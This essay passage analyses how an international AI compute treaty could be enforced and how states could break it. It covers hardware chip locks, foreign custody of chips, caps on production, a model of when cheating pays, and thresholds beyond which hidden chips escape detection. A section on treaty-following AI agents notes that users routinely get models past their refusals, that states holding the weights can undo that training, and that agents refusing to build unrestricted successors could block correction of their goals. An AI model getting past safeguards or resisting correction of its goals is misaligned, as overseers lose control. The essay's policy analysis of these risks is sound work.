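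The United States or China might refuse either device because hospitals, banks and armed forces could come to depend on the same chips, and a rival could then threaten to withhold licences in a dispute over trade or Taiwan. The parties could reduce this risk by letting small clusters and approved models run without a licence.

Each side would also suspect the other of hiding a weakness in the locks. Aarne and Petrie propose that each bloc supply its own security processor for every chip, and that the chip stop if the two disagree. The extra cost seems tolerable, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop locks that could withstand a capable government. Manufacturers would then need more time to build them into new chips or fit them to old ones, so a treaty that came into force next year would have to start without the locks.

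### Chips held in other countries

The parties could place their most important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy a party's chips if that party left the treaty. American companies could still use the chips remotely, as customers of cloud services already do. A departing state would keep its engineers, any models it had copied and any chips it had at home.

This gives the host government great power, because it would control the building and its electricity. The host might give in to threats from the departing state, or take the chips for its own project. Locks that prevented the host from using the chips would reduce the second risk, and dividing each party's chips among several hosts would reduce both.

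A great power has reason to refuse to keep its chips abroad, since the freeze on Russia's central bank assets showed how quickly other governments can block a state's access to what it holds there. The United States and China are unlikely to take that risk with their most valuable computers, especially if their armed forces use them. States would more readily accept foreign custody of new chips they bought together than of chips they already had.

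### Limits on production and removal on exit

Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council would set any cap on chip production, so at first the United States and China would decide. The parties could still replace old chips and expand modestly. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for controlling AI hardware and finds such caps in only two.

A cap on chip output would no longer bind a state that left the treaty. If its factories had been running at half capacity, it could double production the day after its exit. The parties should therefore limit manufacturing capacity as well as output. They have a good starting point, because TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them. Aarne and Petrie point out that no single state has a complete supply chain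 for frontier chips, and that states could deliberately keep it that way.

China would have a strong reason to refuse a cap, because it could preserve the American lead in chips. The United States might also refuse if it expected to outproduce China without one. Both governments want more chip production at home, partly because they fear depending on a supplier that a rival could cut off.

The MIRI draft requires a departing state to surrender chips during the notice period, but this depends on the state's cooperation because it holds the chips until they leave its territory. Even a state that complied would keep its buildings, power supply and engineers' knowledge.

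Removal would work better if combined with licences. The treaty could require the departing state to hand over a quarter of its chips every three months, and the other parties would renew licences for the rest only if it kept to the schedule. A government that stopped halfway would soon have no working chips. But this would make the treaty harder for the United States and China to accept, since they could do little to delay the loss of their chips.

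### Rules fixed in hardware or limits that states can quickly abandon

Aarne and Petrie compare two ways to use secure chips in a treaty. In a verification-based agreement, the chips would provide proof of how their owners had used them, but would not stop anyone from exceeding the agreed ceiling. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips would block prohibited training jobs, and all the major parties would have to sign any change to the rules. A state could not cancel these rules by giving notice of withdrawal. It could still leave gradually by making chips that don't enforce the rules, but the other parties would have time to react.

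Aarne and Petrie think a verification-based agreement would probably be more stable than rules fixed in hardware, even though the hardware rules look like the stronger commitment. Under a verification-based agreement, if one state cheats and the others detect it, they can drop their own limits at once. But if one state secretly finds a way around hardware rules, its rivals' chips are still locked when the rivals discover the breach. The violator could even refuse to sign the updates that its rivals' chips need to keep working. Letting a majority extend the existing rules would prevent this, but the rivals would still be bound by those rules.

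Their model shows why this delay matters. It assigns a value of 1 to continued cooperation and 0 to either losing the race or a catastrophe. A state gains by cheating if W × (1 − p) × q is greater than 1, where W is the value of winning, p is the risk that the race ends in catastrophe, and q is the chance that the first state to cheat wins.

With their values of 1.5 for W and 10% for p, cheating is worth 1.35q. If quick detection under a verification-based agreement keeps q at 55%, cheating is worth 0.74, which is too little to make it worthwhile. If a hidden flaw in the locks raises q to 80%, cheating is worth 1.08, which is enough. Both values of q are illustrative, because nobody knows how large an advantage such a flaw would give.

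The comparison also assumes that a state has found a flaw. If no state has, hardware rules prevent cheating altogether. A verification-based agreement, however, could collapse overnight into a more dangerous race, although in the model the extra danger also deters cheating. If p rises to 30%, cheating is worthwhile only if q is above 95%.

Aarne and Petrie make an exception for cases where breaking the rules for a few hours could give a state a decisive advantage. Its rivals would have no time to respond, so blocking the forbidden work in advance would be safer. In April 2025, Aarne and Petrie did not find such a case particularly plausible.

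The arrangement that is hardest to withdraw from may therefore leave compliant states most exposed when it fails. The five states could agree that any four of them can relax the hardware rules after a proven breach, without the violator's signature. But any four could then change the rules to harm a state that had done nothing wrong. For this reason, Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto.

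### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

A state that wanted to exceed the ceiling might come to rely on AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, to plan the project, write the software and run the data centre. Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, propose that states build their agents to follow instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. If a minister ordered such an agent to prepare a prohibited training run, it would refuse. They argue that states could then make verifiable promises about their agents, if the technical and legal problems can be solved.

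Developers have taken some early steps in this direction. They train models to follow written principles, and the American company Scale AI has marketed a military model, Defense Llama, as trained on material that includes the laws of war. But a model trained on a body of law may not obey it.

Patell and Guest explain that making AI systems reliably refuse certain requests is still unsolved. Users often get models to do things that the developers tried to prevent. A state that runs its own agents also has their weights, so it can easily undo much of the training that makes them refuse. It could also give the forbidden work to people or to other agents.

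Rival governments would therefore need to know that a state's declared agents refuse to violate the treaty and that it has no undeclared ones. The second is particularly hard to check and may require inspectors to track most of the country's computing power. Treaty-following agents would then require much of the same monitoring as a compute ceiling.

The agents might also help build their successors. To preserve the commitment, each generation would have to refuse to build a successor without the same restriction. Patell and Guest warn that this could be dangerous, because developers may need to correct an AI system's goals after discovering a mistake. The same technology could also lock in badly chosen or malicious rules.

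Agents would also need a method for interpreting treaties. Maas and Olasunkanmi consider using the Vienna Convention's general rules, or writing special rules and creating a tribunal for each treaty. Interpretation could be difficult when a state tries to withdraw. If a treaty had no exit clause and a state gave notice anyway, its agents would have to decide whether the notice was valid, and lawyers might disagree about that. If the treaty clearly allowed exit, the agents would presumably stop refusing once the withdrawal took effect. They could prevent a state from exceeding the ceiling after it left only if the designated text provided that the ceiling still applied.

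It is also unclear when a state is legally responsible for what its AI agents do. Maas and Olasunkanmi favour treating an agent's acts as those of the state that deploys it, under an updated reading of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility. That would prevent a government from blaming a breach on its software.

For now, treaty-following agents are better suited to preventing accidental or unauthorised breaches than to stopping a government that has decided to leave. Patell and Guest see some value in including respect for other countries' sovereignty in the documents that set out how a model should behave. Even if developers could get around such a rule, adopting it would signal the government's intentions.

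### What a departing state still knows

Even if a state hands over every chip, its researchers still know how to train models, and a treaty can't remove that knowledge. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. A treaty can restrict their work, and the parties can interview them and track where they are employed.

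Their knowledge also becomes more useful as training methods improve, because a state needs fewer chips to build the same system. Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the level of compute at which a control stops working. They divide enforcement into preventing forbidden uses of monitored chips, ensuring that new chips are monitored, and finding existing unmonitored chips.

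Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first form of monitoring to fail as dangerous systems need less compute, because smaller data centres are harder to distinguish from other buildings. Monitors could still inspect known chips, and a few companies will probably dominate chip production for years. They estimate that the search would stop working at roughly the computing power of 10,000 H100s, though this figure rests on a single analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, and a government that deliberately hides its chips might conceal larger ones.

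How soon a treaty reaches this point depends on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. Scher and colleagues use a rate of about threefold a year, from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. Ho and colleagues estimated that the requirement halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to fourteen months. Their study covered language models from 2012 to 2023, so today's rate may differ.

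Suppose that training a dangerous system now takes 100,000 H100s three months. Inspectors would probably find a data centre of that size. Suppose a state could also hide enough chips to train the same system in ten years, which is too slow to be of much use. The table shows how both cases would change as the compute needed falls.

| | Halves every 14 months | Halves every 8 months | Halves every 5 months |
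|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in compute needed | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 5.3 times |
| Time until 10,000 H100s are enough | 3.9 years | 2.2 years | 1.4 years |
| Time the hidden chips would need after three years | 20 months | 5 months | Less than 1 month |

Progress may also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. A similar discovery would reduce the requirement from 100,000 H100s to about 14,000 almost at once. If a secret project made the discovery, the other parties might have no warning.

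A treaty can slow this decline by restricting research, as the MIRI draft does. If the restrictions lengthened the halving time to two years, it would take more than six and a half years for 10,000 H100s to be enough. But a small research project is much harder to detect than a large data centre, and a state that left the treaty could use any discovery it had made in secret.

The parties would also gain by registering chips early. If every new chip came under monitoring from the start, inspectors would need to search only for chips made before the treaty. Each year of delay adds to the number of chips they would have to find.

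The MIRI draft lets a departing state keep clusters of up to 16 H100s, and that limit would also have to fall. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, then four years from now 16 H100s could do what about 1,000 can do today, which is enough to reach the draft's ceiling in about a month. With a halving time of fourteen months, they could do the work of about 170, and with five months, about 12,000. Scher and colleagues accept that the limit may have to come down, perhaps to eight H100s, but chips become harder to find as the permitted clusters get smaller.
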